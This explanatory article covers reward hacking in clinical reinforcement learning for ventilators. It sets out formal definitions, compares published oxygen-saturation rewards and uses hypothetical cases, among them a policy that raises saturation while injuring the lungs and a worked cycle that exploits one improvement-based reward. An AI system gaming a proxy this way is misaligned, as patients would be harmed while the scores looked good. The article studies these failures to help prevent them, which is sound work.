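# Proxy gaming in clinical reinforcement learning: oxygen-saturation targets and other cases in ventilation and medical control

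## Reinforcement learning and automatic control in intensive care

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that maximize a numerical score, called the reward. Since the early 2000s, researchers have applied it to treatments that clinicians adjust repeatedly, such as sedatives, blood thinners and mechanical ventilator settings. The true objective is what the program's designers want for the patient, such as survival with good function. Because survival becomes known late, designers often use a proxy reward based on something they can measure sooner, such as oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Proxy gaming, also known as reward hacking, occurs when a program increases the proxy reward without improving the true objective, or while making it worse.

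Ventilators are a natural place to study proxy gaming because their settings can quickly improve a reading while slowly harming the lungs. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 40% of patients in intensive care are on a ventilator at any given hour.

### An hour on the ventilator

A hypothetical 64-year-old man, 170 cm tall, has severe pneumonia and is on a ventilator, with a tube in his windpipe. His settings are close to the averages that Theilen, Huhle and colleagues (2026) reported in *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* for about 10,000 recorded intensive-care stays. The ventilator gives him 20 breaths a minute of gas that is 45% oxygen, compared with 21% in room air; clinicians call this fraction FiO2. At the end of each breath, it keeps a pressure of 7 cmH2O (centimetres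 of water) in his lungs, called the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP). The volume of each breath, or tidal volume, is 7.7 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, which is about 510 millilitres for him. Clinicians calculate predicted body weight from height and sex because lung size depends on those and not on girth.

A clip on the patient's finger continuously estimates his oxygen saturation (SpO2). Monitors track his heart rate and blood pressure, and the ventilator records its own pressures and volumes. Someone has to draw arterial blood to measure its oxygen pressure (PaO2), carbon dioxide and acidity, and to measure its oxygen saturation directly (SaO2). Drawing blood is unpleasant for the patient and may happen only every few hours, so everyone works from the last result until the next sample.

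Ten minutes into the hour, the patient's SpO2 falls from 96% to 89%. The nurse can raise FiO2 to 60%, and the reading will probably recover within minutes. The doctor can instead raise PEEP, which keeps small air sacs from collapsing as he breathes out, so that more of the lung takes up oxygen. But higher pressure in the chest can also hinder the return of blood to the heart and lower his blood pressure. Tidal volume and breathing rate mainly determine how much carbon dioxide he clears. These settings keep him alive while antibiotics and his own defences fight the pneumonia, which the ventilator cannot cure.

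They can also hurt him. Excessive pressures and volumes stretch and damage lung tissue, which clinicians call ventilator-induced lung injury. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual protective limits as a tidal volume of about 6 millilitres per kilogram and a plateau pressure (the pressure in the lungs when airflow pauses after a breath in) below 30 cmH2O. For this man, the volume limit is about 400 millilitres, well under what he is getting. His case is not unusual, since one study cited in the paper found that only 37–42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation. Too much oxygen is also toxic, and long ventilation brings pneumonia and a weakened diaphragm.

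Saturation responds to a change of ventilator setting almost at once, but lung injury builds up over hours or days and the monitor doesn't measure it directly. By the end of the hour, the man's saturation can have improved even though his lungs are in worse condition. The review *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) warns that harmful patterns of pressure and volume may come before any change in oxygenation.

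### State, action, reward and return

So that a program can learn to manage this hour of care, researchers model it as a Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken.

The state is the list of numbers that describes the patient at one moment, such as age, weight, heart rate, SpO2 and the latest blood results. Prasad and colleagues used 32 of them. The list is never complete. A patient too weak to protect his airway may look ready to come off the ventilator, because hospital charts do not record that weakness directly. An action is a choice of treatment for the next interval, such as setting FiO2 to 60% and leaving PEEP and tidal volume unchanged. After each action the program receives a reward, which is a single number. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Beyond Prediction* that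 clinical designs usually mix short-term rewards, often from a severity score, with long-term ones such as survival. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action.

The program does not try to maximize the next reward alone. It maximizes the return, the sum of all rewards to the end of treatment, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

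Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get.

Even when a designer includes survival in the reward, a low discount factor (γ) can make a program's early choices depend mostly on something else. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a policy called DeepVent that chooses settings every four hours for three days, a total of 18 decisions. Its final reward is +1 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −1 if not. They trained it with a γ of 0.75, so at the first decision the 2-point difference between survival and death is discounted to 2 × 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.015. With a γ of 0.99 it would be about 1.7. DeepVent also receives smaller rewards along the way for changes in a severity score,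 and at a γ of 0.75, a first-step change of 2% of that score's range outweighs survival in the return.

### Learning from old records

A program can learn to play a video game by trial and error, but it can't try random tidal volumes on patients. Kondrup and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both rule out such experiments as unethical. Developers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from records of past treatment. Much of the ventilation work uses MIMIC-III, a public database that covers 61,532 intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

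Each record supplies a state, the setting a clinician chose, a reward and the next state. Q-learning, the most common family of methods, estimates the expected return from each action in each state. For every record, it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After many passes through the records, the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

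The action that looks best may be one that clinicians rarely took. The records cannot correct an estimate that is too high for such an action, and a method that always picks the highest estimate will favor those errors. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided six ventilator settings into ranges, giving 26,880 possible combinations, of which only 1,870 appeared in its data. Conservative Q-learning, the method behind DeepVent, lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the records. Testing has the same problem as training, so developers rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a new policy would have scored.

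Choosing the reward is also difficult. If it depends only on whether the patient lived, the 18 decisions in the man's case receive a single score. He may die on day 40 of something that no ventilator setting could have changed. To work out which decision mattered, the program has to compare a great many patients who differ in many ways. Yousuf and colleagues also object on medical grounds that mortality depends heavily on the underlying disease and on other illnesses, so it is a poor measure of how well someone ran the ventilator.

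Designers respond with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning before the final outcome is known. Vital signs are an obvious choice for these rewards because they are measured often and already in the record. Most proxies enter clinical reinforcement learning this way, and the motive is reasonable, but the measured gain can be modest. On an off-policy estimate that counted only survival, DeepVent scored 0.743 with its intermediate reward and 0.729 without it, while the recorded physicians scored 0.502. Nearly all of its estimated advantage over physicians therefore remained without vital signs in the reward.

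### Written rules and learned policies

Hospitals already have automatic control of ventilators, and it does not need machine learning. In closed-loop control, a machine automatically adjusts treatment in response to measurements. The review *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury* (2025) describes a widely studied commercial system, IntelliVent-ASV, in which clinicians set the targets. The ventilator adjusts how much air it moves each minute according to the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, and adjusts its oxygen supply according to SpO2. Such a machine could have raised FiO2 during the man's bad ten minutes, before the nurse reached the bed.

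Engineers wrote the rules of that loop. Some controllers use fuzzy logic, which replaces hard thresholds with graded categories such as "moderate effort". Experts still have to define those categories, as Muñoz, Fernández-Araujo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence in ARDS* (acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure). In reinforcement learning, an algorithm instead derives the rules from data and a reward, and may store them in a neural network that no one can read line by line.

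Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, observe that rule-based systems behave predictably and that staff can update them by hand, for instance after a drug safety alert, but that updating a learned system requires new data that may not exist yet. A rule-based ventilator can also target the wrong number, but it does so in a way its makers specified, and a clinician can look up the rule, whereas a learned policy may earn its reward in a way that nobody anticipated.

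Whether a system is learned is also separate from whether it operates automatically, since a written rule can control the ventilator directly and a learned policy may only display a suggestion. Evidence about closed-loop machines that run on fixed rules is therefore not evidence about learned policies, even when both respond to SpO2.

### Ventilation policies since 2017

The first of these policies, developed by Prasad and colleagues, was designed only to decide when a patient was ready to be weaned off the ventilator. Every ten minutes, it chose whether the ventilator should be on or off and which of four levels of sedation to use. The reward favoured stable vital signs and successful removal of the breathing tube, and it penalized time on the ventilator, failed breathing trials and reinsertion of the tube. The researchers excluded admissions that did not end in a successful discharge, reasoning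 that deaths in intensive care are due more to other causes than to weaning. This choice is defensible, but it means that the data included no patients who died during their admission.

*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine and colleagues, 2021) describes VentAI, a system that chose three ventilator settings (PEEP, FiO2 and tidal volume) in four-hour steps and learned from mortality. It recommended tidal volumes of 5–7.5 millilitres per kilogram about three times as often as clinicians had used them, which is at least a shift in the direction that protective guidelines recommend. Its estimated return was 83.3, against 51.1 for the physicians. DeepVent, first released in 2022, chose the same three settings but used a deep neural network and the conservative form of Q-learning. An otherwise similar program without the conservative form recommended PEEP as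 high as 15 cmH2O, a level physicians rarely used.

Later work has mostly changed the reward or how the program is tested. Yousuf and colleagues replaced mortality with ventilator-free days, the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period, usually 28 days, and added safe ranges for blood gases and vital signs. According to the literature survey in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), other groups have built in clinical guidelines or estimates of the program's uncertainty. Yu and colleagues gave their program a memory of the patient's recent history and tested it on 98 simulated patients. Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, compared seven offline algorithms in their own simulator. Unlike hospital records, simulated patients respond to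 each new setting, but only in ways the simulator's equations allow.

The newest policy is VentPilot, which a group from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic and two New York institutions published on 1 October 2026 in a study of 4,296 adults. Patients whose actual care resembled VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a group of 283 in Seoul and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. Azra Bihorac, whose research group works on such methods, explained in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) that no one was treated on VentPilot's advice, and that clinicians may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient is easy to manage. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences between patients.

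### At the bedside today

As of December 2026, no published study shows a learned policy setting a ventilator on its own, or giving clinicians ventilator advice that they then follow. The closest is IntelliLung, a European project that runs a learned policy in working intensive care units without showing staff its output. The policy, trained on three public databases with a version of conservative Q-learning, uses live patient data to recommend FiO2, PEEP, breathing rate and tidal volume or pressure. Patients receive the usual local care. Theilen and colleagues plan to include 530 patients and measure how much of the time clinicians' settings fall within the recommended ranges. They say this tests whether the system works technically on live data, not whether it helps patients. Recruitment had begun at the lead site by August 2025, according to the European Union's progress report, CORDIS's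 *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*. The trial registration, as reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, gives a completion date of the end of 2027.

*IntelliLung*, by Huhle, Koch and colleagues, describes a strictly advisory system. A clinician accepts or rejects every suggestion, so even the finished product would not run the ventilator.

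Other kinds of systems do give bedside advice on ventilator settings. The trial registry ISRCTN lists a study of the Beacon Caresystem in patients with ARDS, which compares doctors who have the system's advice with doctors who do not. The system uses mathematical models of the patient's physiology rather than a policy learned by reinforcement. A 2022 registry entry, *Machine Learning Ventilator Decision System VS. Standard Controlled Ventilation*, describes a trial comparing a machine-learning system with standard ventilation. The registration is only a plan for a trial, but it is a reason not to assume that no patient has ever been ventilated on a learned system's advice.

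AI systems for intensive care have generally been slow to move from patient records to use with patients. The systematic review *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) covered 1,263 studies, of which only 25 (2%) had reached clinical integration.

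## What counts as gaming a clinical proxy

In 2019, Challen and colleagues listed safety problems that clinical AI might cause in a table. One example is an autonomous ventilator that learns to maintain short-term oxygenation but causes long-term lung damage. The table classes this as a "negative side effect", although it looks like a plain case of proxy gaming. The only example under "reward hacking" is an automatic pump for heparin, a blood thinner, that brings the patient's clotting time to target whenever someone measures it but fails to control it over the long term. Both examples are hypothetical, and Challen and colleagues called such problems "merely theoretical in medicine" at the time.

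### Side effects and reward hacking

The two categories come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A negative side effect occurs when the objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the environment. For example, the robot could knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Reward hacking occurs when an easy solution formally maximizes the objective but defeats its purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes.

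The vase has nothing to do with whether the floor is clean, but the lungs are part of the patient, whose health the ventilator's designer chose oxygenation to represent. A ventilator that damages the lungs has therefore failed at its task. Challen and colleagues give a second example of a side effect, a heparin schedule so demanding that it delays the patient's other medicines. This is closer to the vase example, although if the true objective is the patient's health, the delay also counts as a failure at the task.

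Their distinction has some basis. Raising oxygen and pressure is the ordinary way to raise saturation, and the blood really does carry more oxygen afterwards. The pump's behavior is more unusual, and it makes the hours between blood tests look better than they were. Consistent with this distinction, Challen and colleagues describe reward hacking as finding an "unexpected way" to achieve the reward. But a lung specialist would expect the ventilator's behavior and a programmer might not, and the patient is equally injured either way. The distinction is more useful for choosing a repair, since the ventilator's reward needs a term for lung injury and the pump's reward needs more frequent measurements.

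### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) for the return that a policy π can expect under the proxy reward, and J_true(π) for its expected return under the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

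In words, a switch from π to π′ raises the score and leaves the patient worse off.

Their example of a robot that cleans three rooms carries over to intensive care. Suppose good oxygenation, undamaged lungs and stable blood pressure are each worth one point to a patient, but the reward counts only oxygenation. The reward is hackable because a policy that achieves only oxygenation scores higher than one that achieves only the other two, which is worth twice as much to the patient. If the reward counts oxygenation and lungs but omits blood pressure, it never ranks a policy above one that is worth more to the patient, because the omitted item is not worth more than a counted one. If blood pressure is worth three points, the reward is hackable again.

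Safe omissions of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may choose treatments at random, with any probabilities, then a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. The proof is short if policies can toss a weighted coin once, at the start of treatment. Suppose the proxy is unhackable, and take a policy that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both. Mixing them in different proportions gives every level of return in between. If, for example, a third policy matched the mix with 60% of the best policy on the proxy but the 40% mix on the true objective, it would score higher than the 50% mix on the proxy and lower on the true objective, so the proxy would be hackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy.

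Discarding the policies with poor proxy scores does not help. Exceptions always exist when the list of policies is finite, but a particular clinical reward may not be among them. The list is finite, for example, when a system picks one setting from a finite menu in each of finitely many states.

Nearly every clinical proxy can be gamed by this standard, so the definition is a poor way to tell good proxies from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict." It even counts treatments that would help patients but score badly, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy does good or harm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes misspecification, a proxy's failure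 to preserve the true ranking, from hacking, in which optimization raises the proxy while degrading the true objective.

### Proxies that hold under ordinary care

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, began from how designers choose a proxy. A designer usually pictures normal behavior and picks a measurement that goes along with the goal under that behavior. The formal version requires a positive correlation:

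$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}-\operatorname{mean}(\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}\cdot\frac{R-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right] > 0$$

Here R̃ is the proxy reward, R is the true reward, and σ is the standard deviation of each. The average is over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, which in a hospital would naturally be the care that clinicians already give. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

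A proxy can pass the first test and then fail, as this example with invented numbers shows. In the example, a ventilated patient's hours fall into three kinds.

| Kind of hour | Proxy reward | True reward | Share under ordinary care | Share under optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation on target, gentle settings | 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Saturation slightly low, gentle settings | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
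| Saturation on target, harsh settings | 1 | −2 | 5% | 30% |

Under ordinary care, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.47, so rewarding saturation looks sensible. Clinicians seldom use harsh ventilator settings, and the hours in which they do hardly affect the correlation. The optimized policy uses harsh settings whenever gentle ones leave saturation low. Its average proxy reward rises from 0.75 to 1, while the average true reward falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

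Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in four simulated tasks, including insulin dosing, and in a toy grid world. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy trained on the proxy without constraints scored lower than the base policy on the true reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that the definition lets the two rewards diverge without limit in states the base policy never reaches, and optimization may lead a policy into those states.

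This account is easier to apply at the bedside than Skalse and colleagues' because it compares one actual policy with one actual standard of care, but the result depends heavily on the standard. Marklund and colleagues object that the reference policy is a free choice, so a policy can fall below a very good one without being harmful. They add that a single reference point cannot distinguish a slightly worse policy from a disastrous one. In ventilation, the reference is at least as likely to be too poor. Because so much recorded care falls short of lung-protective settings, a policy could injure many patients' lungs and still do no worse than recorded practice. Marklund and colleagues' own baseline is the value attained if nobody deploys the system, which for a hospital means the care its patients would otherwise have received.

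A usable clinical definition can borrow from both accounts. A policy games a proxy when four conditions hold:

- the proxy went along with patients' health under ordinary care;
- a training algorithm, or a person, selected the policy for its proxy score;
- the policy really does raise that score in use;
- patients do no better than they would have done under ordinary care, or do worse.

Challen and colleagues' ventilator and their heparin pump both qualify, provided that their patients end up no better off.

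### Wrong weights, wrong concept, narrow scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examine how a reasonable proxy becomes open to gaming. They name three faults, all of which have clinical counterparts.

A proxy can include the right considerations but give them the wrong weights. The ventilation study *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* used a reward that balances changes in SpO2 against a penalty for aggressive settings (high tidal volumes or high FiO2). Two coefficients set the balance, and the researchers tuned them by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the records and checks on another. There is no sign that they chose badly, but patient records don't establish how much lung injury is acceptable for a one-point gain in saturation. If the penalty is too small, a policy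 could use very large breaths for trivial gains in saturation. A low discount factor such as DeepVent's also distorts the weights.

A proxy has the wrong concept when it uses a different quantity to capture the goal. Pan and colleagues call this fault ontological and give the example of a traffic controller that maximizes average speed when the goal is short commutes. *medDreamer* (2025), a system for sepsis and ventilation, gives its ventilation policy points for each step with SpO2 between 94% and 98%, and more points for a mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg. For a reading outside its range, it deducts half the points that a reading inside would earn. The policy earns the same points for two patients with the same readings, even if the ventilator settings are injuring one patient's lungs. *medDreamer* also adds a final reward for survival, which counteracts this only as far as its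 weight allows.

A proxy's scope is too narrow when it measures the right thing over only part of the time or space that matters. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets. The heparin pump has this fault because its reward covers only the moments when someone draws blood, not the hours between. The imaginary ventilator's main fault is a wrong concept. Its reward leaves out lung damage, just as an epidemic-control reward that Pan and colleagues put in that class left out political cost.

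A faulty proxy does not always lead to gaming. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in four simulations (traffic, an epidemic, diabetes and a video game), and training on the proxy lowered the true reward in five cases. Those five were one of the four wrongly weighted proxies, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine hand-made cases are too few to rank the faults, let alone to estimate how common each is in hospitals. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward stayed positively correlated during the gaming. A developer who finds a positive correlation in the records has therefore established the first of the four conditions but has not ruled out the last.

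In the diabetes simulation, what counts as gaming also depends on which reward the designer treats as true. Pan and colleagues made health risk the proxy and treatment cost the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient may want the cheapest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles. A policy that spends freely on insulin to reduce risk could therefore be gaming in the first version but behaving as intended in the second.

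### Failures that resemble gaming

Value overestimation is the easiest failure to confuse with gaming, because both lead a policy towards treatments that clinicians rarely chose. But a policy based on inflated estimates would score worse on the proxy than predicted if anyone used it, so it fails the third condition. Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish the problem of thin data coverage in offline learning from reward hacking, which comes from a misspecified reward. Amodei and colleagues provide a test: a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Overestimation is the likelier explanation for the unusually high PEEP that DeepVent's non-conservative counterpart recommended. More records of patients at such pressures would have helped there, but they would not fix a policy that correctly predicts a saturation of 96% and injures the lungs to reach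 it.

If a faulty finger clip reads three points too high, the proxy overstates the patient's condition whatever the policy does. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) would count this as reward hacking, because it defines the term as the existence of any state and action for which the proxy reward far exceeds the true one. That definition is too broad for clinical use, because it would make every badly calibrated oximeter a case of gaming. The fault becomes gaming once training favors treatments because they make the clip read high. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering, in which a program interferes with its own sensors, as a special case of reward hacking.

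Simulators raise a similar question, because a policy trained on simulated patients can exploit an error in the equations instead of a flaw in the reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected machine behavior, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) classify flawed rewards and flawed environments separately. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment specify the task together. If a lung simulator has no equation for injury, for example, it makes little difference whether a developer attributes the problem to the reward or the environment.

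A target that was wrong from the start can also be mistaken for gaming. Laidlaw and colleagues give the extreme example of a reward with its sign reversed. A ventilator rewarded for low saturation would quickly harm patients, but this would not be gaming, because low saturation was never a proxy for health. Less extreme cases are harder to classify. The definition requires only a correlation above zero, so a measurement with a correlation of 0.02 counts as a proxy, and the line between a weak proxy and a wrong target is partly a matter of judgment.

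### Hard cases

A ventilator that adjusts oxygen by fixed rules may hold SpO2 on target and still do harm. The controller cannot game the target on its own because it does not search for better-scoring rules, and Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean a search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward. Its engineers can game the target by running that search by hand. If they try fifty versions of the rules and keep the one with the most time on target, that version may have scored best because its settings are harsh. Without such tuning, harm from a fixed rule is an ordinary design error. Challen and colleagues note that rule-based decision support, though predictable, has sometimes introduced safety problems of its own.

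The second hard case is a nurse who treats the monitor reading instead of the patient. Raising FiO2 when saturation drops to 89% is normally good care. But suppose the hospital ranks its units by hours on target, and the nurse learns to turn up the oxygen without treating the cause of the drop. All four conditions can then hold with no machine learning involved. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar human example, in which universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. The nurse's case also exposes a weakness in any definition that relies on ordinary care. If the whole unit treats the reading this way, its records will contain the habit, a policy trained on them will copy it, and a comparison with the base policy won't reveal the problem.

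The hardest case to classify is a policy that meets its target without harming or helping the patient. Neither formal account counts this as gaming, because both Skalse and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues require the true return to fall. Laidlaw and colleagues say that merely mediocre results need not be reward hacking. Clinical researchers have used the term more loosely. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design that covers sepsis, ventilation and kidney support, found that policies trained with simple intermediate rewards often did well on a survival score but very poorly on another of its three measures. It calls this reward hacking, and says the policies collected bonuses for stability by keeping patients in a "safe but non-improving state" instead of moving them towards discharge. This is stronger evidence than the 2019 thought experiment, but it comes from scores computed on old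 records, not from patients treated on such a policy's advice.

There is a good medical reason to side with *medR* and keep "no better" in the fourth condition. An extra week on a ventilator harms even a patient who stays stable. Intensive care that doesn't help usually does some harm, and a reward that counts a stable day as a success doesn't capture that harm. The drawback of the looser definition is that a finding of "no better" depends on how sensitive the study is. A small trial can easily miss a real benefit, and its failure to find one would not show that a policy was gaming its proxy.

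### Whether gaming requires intent

Some readers will object to the word "gaming" because people game a system when they know its purpose and choose to get around it, whereas a table of estimated returns has no knowledge and makes no choices. The machine-learning literature largely agrees that such programs lack this understanding. Dharna and colleagues describe programs in a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack that accumulated points by killing monsters on the early levels without progressing towards the goal of the game, and comment that the programs "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Amodei and colleagues similarly observe that, for a program that exploits a bug in its reward, the bug is simply part of how the environment works. The case for intent is even weaker for policies trained on hospital records, because they could not try out actions during training.

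The formal definitions compare scores with outcomes. Like the four conditions, they don't mention knowledge or purpose, so the same definition can cover both a nurse and a neural network. The nurse may well know what she is doing, which matters for deciding whether to blame her but doesn't change the effect on the patient's lungs.

A more serious form of the objection is that "gaming" shifts responsibility from the people who wrote the reward to the program that followed it. The word can be used that way, and this would be a bad habit in medicine, where someone has to answer for an injury. But carelessness by designers does not fully explain bad rewards. Amodei and colleagues argue that they arise from general causes, such as goals that a system can only partly observe. Avoiding lung injury is one such goal.

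## Oxygen saturation as a reward

Oxygen saturation is a convenient reward. Finger clips report it continuously, and *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024) describes such clips as inexpensive and widely available. Clinicians take arterial samples much less often. For *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), staff at 24 English intensive care units collected about six arterial results per patient over 24 hours.

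Saturation also matters for its own sake, because severe hypoxaemia (too little oxygen in the blood) can damage the brain within minutes and kill. A reward based only on survival may give a policy little guidance about saturation. When Yousuf and colleagues trained IntelliLung on mortality alone, its value estimates had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how well patients' oxygen, acidity and other measurements stayed within safe ranges. With safe ranges and ventilator-free days in the reward, the correlation was 0.37. Some of that increase is automatic because the second reward includes the ranges, but the near-zero correlation under the mortality-only reward is a fair argument for adding an oxygen term.

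### Four published formulas

Designers who put saturation in the reward disagree about which values deserve credit. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, reward the change in saturation over each four-hour step, but only if it is below 95% both before and after. They also subtract a penalty for aggressive settings:

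$$r = \begin{cases} S_{t+1}-S_t & \text{if } S_t<95 \text{ and } S_{t+1}<95\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\;-\;0.375\,[V_T\ge 10]\;-\;0.75\,[\text{FiO}_2\ge 0.6]$$

S is the saturation in per cent, and V_T is the tidal volume in millilitres per kilogram. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Increases in saturation at or above 95% earn no reward because excess oxygen can be harmful. The August 2026 study *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* uses the same formula to compare ways of including clinicians' notes while keeping the clinical goal fixed.

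The other three formulas reward a range of readings. For saturation, *medDreamer* uses

$$r = a\,[94\le S_{t+1}\le 98]\;-\;\tfrac{a}{2}\,[S_{t+1}<94 \text{ or } S_{t+1}>98]$$

where a is a constant weight. It adds a term of the same form for blood pressure, and none for ventilator settings. An earlier system called EZ-Vent used practically the same range. Its developers, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, chose it because some trials had found more deaths at saturations below 93%, while others had found no such increase when patients stayed between 94% and 98%.

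IntelliLung's reward gives the weighted share of seven measurements that lie within their safe ranges:

$$r_{\text{range}} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,[\,l_i\le p_i\le u_i\,]$$

Here p_i is a measurement, l_i and u_i are its limits, and w_i is its weight. SpO2, arterial saturation (SaO2) and arterial oxygen pressure (PaO2) each have a weight of 2, so oxygen accounts for half of the total weight of 12. The range is 88–96% for SpO2 and SaO2, and 55–80 mmHg for PaO2. Carbon dioxide, acidity, blood pressure and heart rate make up the rest of the weight. The full reward also includes ventilator-free days and a time penalty, but not FiO2 or PEEP.

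Ward, Asmar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics*, built a different kind of controller. It learns to predict how a simulated patient will respond to the ventilator, tries 1,024 sequences of settings on that prediction, and chooses its next settings according to the predicted rewards. Its term for saturation is

$$r = 0.5 - 0.25\,d(S)$$

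where d(S) is the number of percentage points by which the reading lies outside 88–95%. The controller also loses reward as its settings become stronger.

The table shows the saturation term for two patients with steady readings, one at 90% and the other at 97%. Each system has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| System | What earns credit | Score at 90% | Score at 97% |
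|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Rises that stay below 95% | 0 | 0 |
| *medDreamer* | 94–98% | −a/2 | +a |
| IntelliLung (Yousuf and colleagues) | 88–96% | +1/6 | 0 |
| Ward and colleagues | 88–95% | +0.5 | 0 |

*medDreamer* penalizes a saturation of 90%, while IntelliLung gives it credit. At 97%, *medDreamer* gives full credit and IntelliLung gives none. Medical arguments support both ranges, and trials of oxygen targets bear on which is better. But two policies trained on the same records, one with each reward, could give the same patient opposite advice about oxygen while each scored well on its own reward.

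### Paying for a rise

Lee and colleagues' formula avoids most of this disagreement because it rewards improvement, but it has two peculiarities of its own.

As long as saturation stays below 95%, gains and losses cancel, so a patient who goes from 85% to 94% and back adds nothing to the total. However, a step that starts or ends at 95% or above doesn't count, so a fall from 96% to 85% loses no points. Suppose a patient's saturation goes from 85% to 94%, then to 96%, then back to 85%. The policy earns nine points for the first step and none for the other two, and it can repeat the cycle. Six rounds would fill the three days that the study covers and earn 54 points, before discounting and penalties. The policy would earn only nine points if the patient rose to 94% and stayed there, and none if the patient went straight from 85% to 96%. Lee and colleagues report no policy that behaves this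 way, and nobody can control a real patient's saturation this precisely. But the example shows that a reward for improvement can give a higher total for an unstable patient than for a stable one.

The other peculiarity is that the penalty accumulates. Suppose a patient's saturation stays at 89% on moderate oxygen and at 94% on an FiO2 of 60%. Raising FiO2 earns five points once but loses 0.75 points every four-hour step, so after seven steps the total penalty exceeds the gain. The formula therefore favors high oxygen only if the patient has 24 hours or less left in the recorded episode, whereas a clinician would decide by how ill the patient was.

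### The flat top of the saturation curve

Haemoglobin, which carries nearly all the oxygen in the blood, fills up as oxygen pressure rises, and once it is nearly full more pressure makes little difference. A widely used approximation by the physiologist John Severinghaus gives the saturation S, in per cent, at an oxygen pressure of P mmHg:

$$S = \frac{100}{1+\dfrac{23{,}400}{P^3+150P}}$$

Oxygen saturation is about 75% at an oxygen partial pressure of 40 mmHg, 91% at 60 mmHg, 96% at 80 mmHg, 98% at 100 mmHg and 99.9% at 300 mmHg. Fever or acidity shifts this saturation curve somewhat, but it keeps its shape.

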